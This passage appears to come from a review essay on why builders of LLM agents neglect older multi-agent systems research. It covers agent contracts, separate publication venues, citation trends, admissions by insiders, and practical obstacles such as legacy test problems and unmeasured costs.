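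Some old solutions also rest on assumptions that LLM agents don't meet. *Agent Contracts* (2026) builds on the Contract Net and on research into norms, but points out that a harness typically creates an LLM agent for one task and then discards it. Penalizing such an agent for breaking a promise achieves nothing, so the paper proposes relying on limits built into the system. Mirsky and colleagues accept that old guarantees can fail when a model misreads language or a tool has unexpected effects. *Foundations of Agentic Systems Theory* (2026), which announces a workshop on how agents interact, says it isn't yet clear how well existing theory applies.

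La Malfa and colleagues discuss another defense, that a central program directing the agents is enough for most practical work. CooperBench's results with a lead agent give this defense some support, at least for small programming jobs.

### Why the gap exists

The best-supported explanation is that the two groups publish in different places. Petrova and colleagues describe research on multi-agent systems, the Semantic Web (an effort to make web pages readable by machines) and LLM agents as three communities with separate publication venues. In their counts, newcomers also appear to far outnumber veterans. Papers matching "FIPA ACL" or "agent communication language" peaked at 43.6 per 100,000 computer science publications in 2003, while papers matching "agentic AI" reached 806.6 per 100,000 in the first five months of 2026. The comparison is rough because the first search covers only one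 branch of the older research.

Separate venues may not have caused the neglect of the older work. Sanmay Das told Robohub that newcomers to AAMAS seemed eager to learn from that work, and guessed that attitudes at the big machine-learning conferences were different. The separation may also be shrinking, since AAMAS (2026) had a main track on generative and agentic AI, and La Malfa and colleagues took their complaint to NeurIPS.

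The older research community is partly responsible. Dignum and Dignum acknowledge that it failed to communicate and use its own work. Das adds that nobody in it foresaw such powerful language models. These admissions are credible because they come from insiders, but they don't show how much difference better publicity would have made.

The pace of work is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nguyen and Eger's interpretation of the citation data supports it, and Botti notes that development platforms used to appear slowly and now arrive in large numbers. But nobody has shown that product teams would read more old papers if they had more time. Botti also suggests that marketing encouraged the new vocabulary, which is plausible but untested.

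The old test problems may put builders off, but this is pure conjecture. Someone designing a coding tool has no obvious reason to open an article about helicopter pilots or about scheduling office meetings in 2000, and the setting makes the useful part of each easy to miss. A survey of builders could test this cheaply.

The mathematics may also be an obstacle, because the formulas require numbers for the harm of a mistake or the annoyance of a question, and few companies have measured either. The value-of-information experiments are indirect evidence of this, since the researchers had to supply such numbers themselves. But missing numbers can't be the only reason, because builders have also passed over ideas that need none, such as having the harness watch for delayed tasks.
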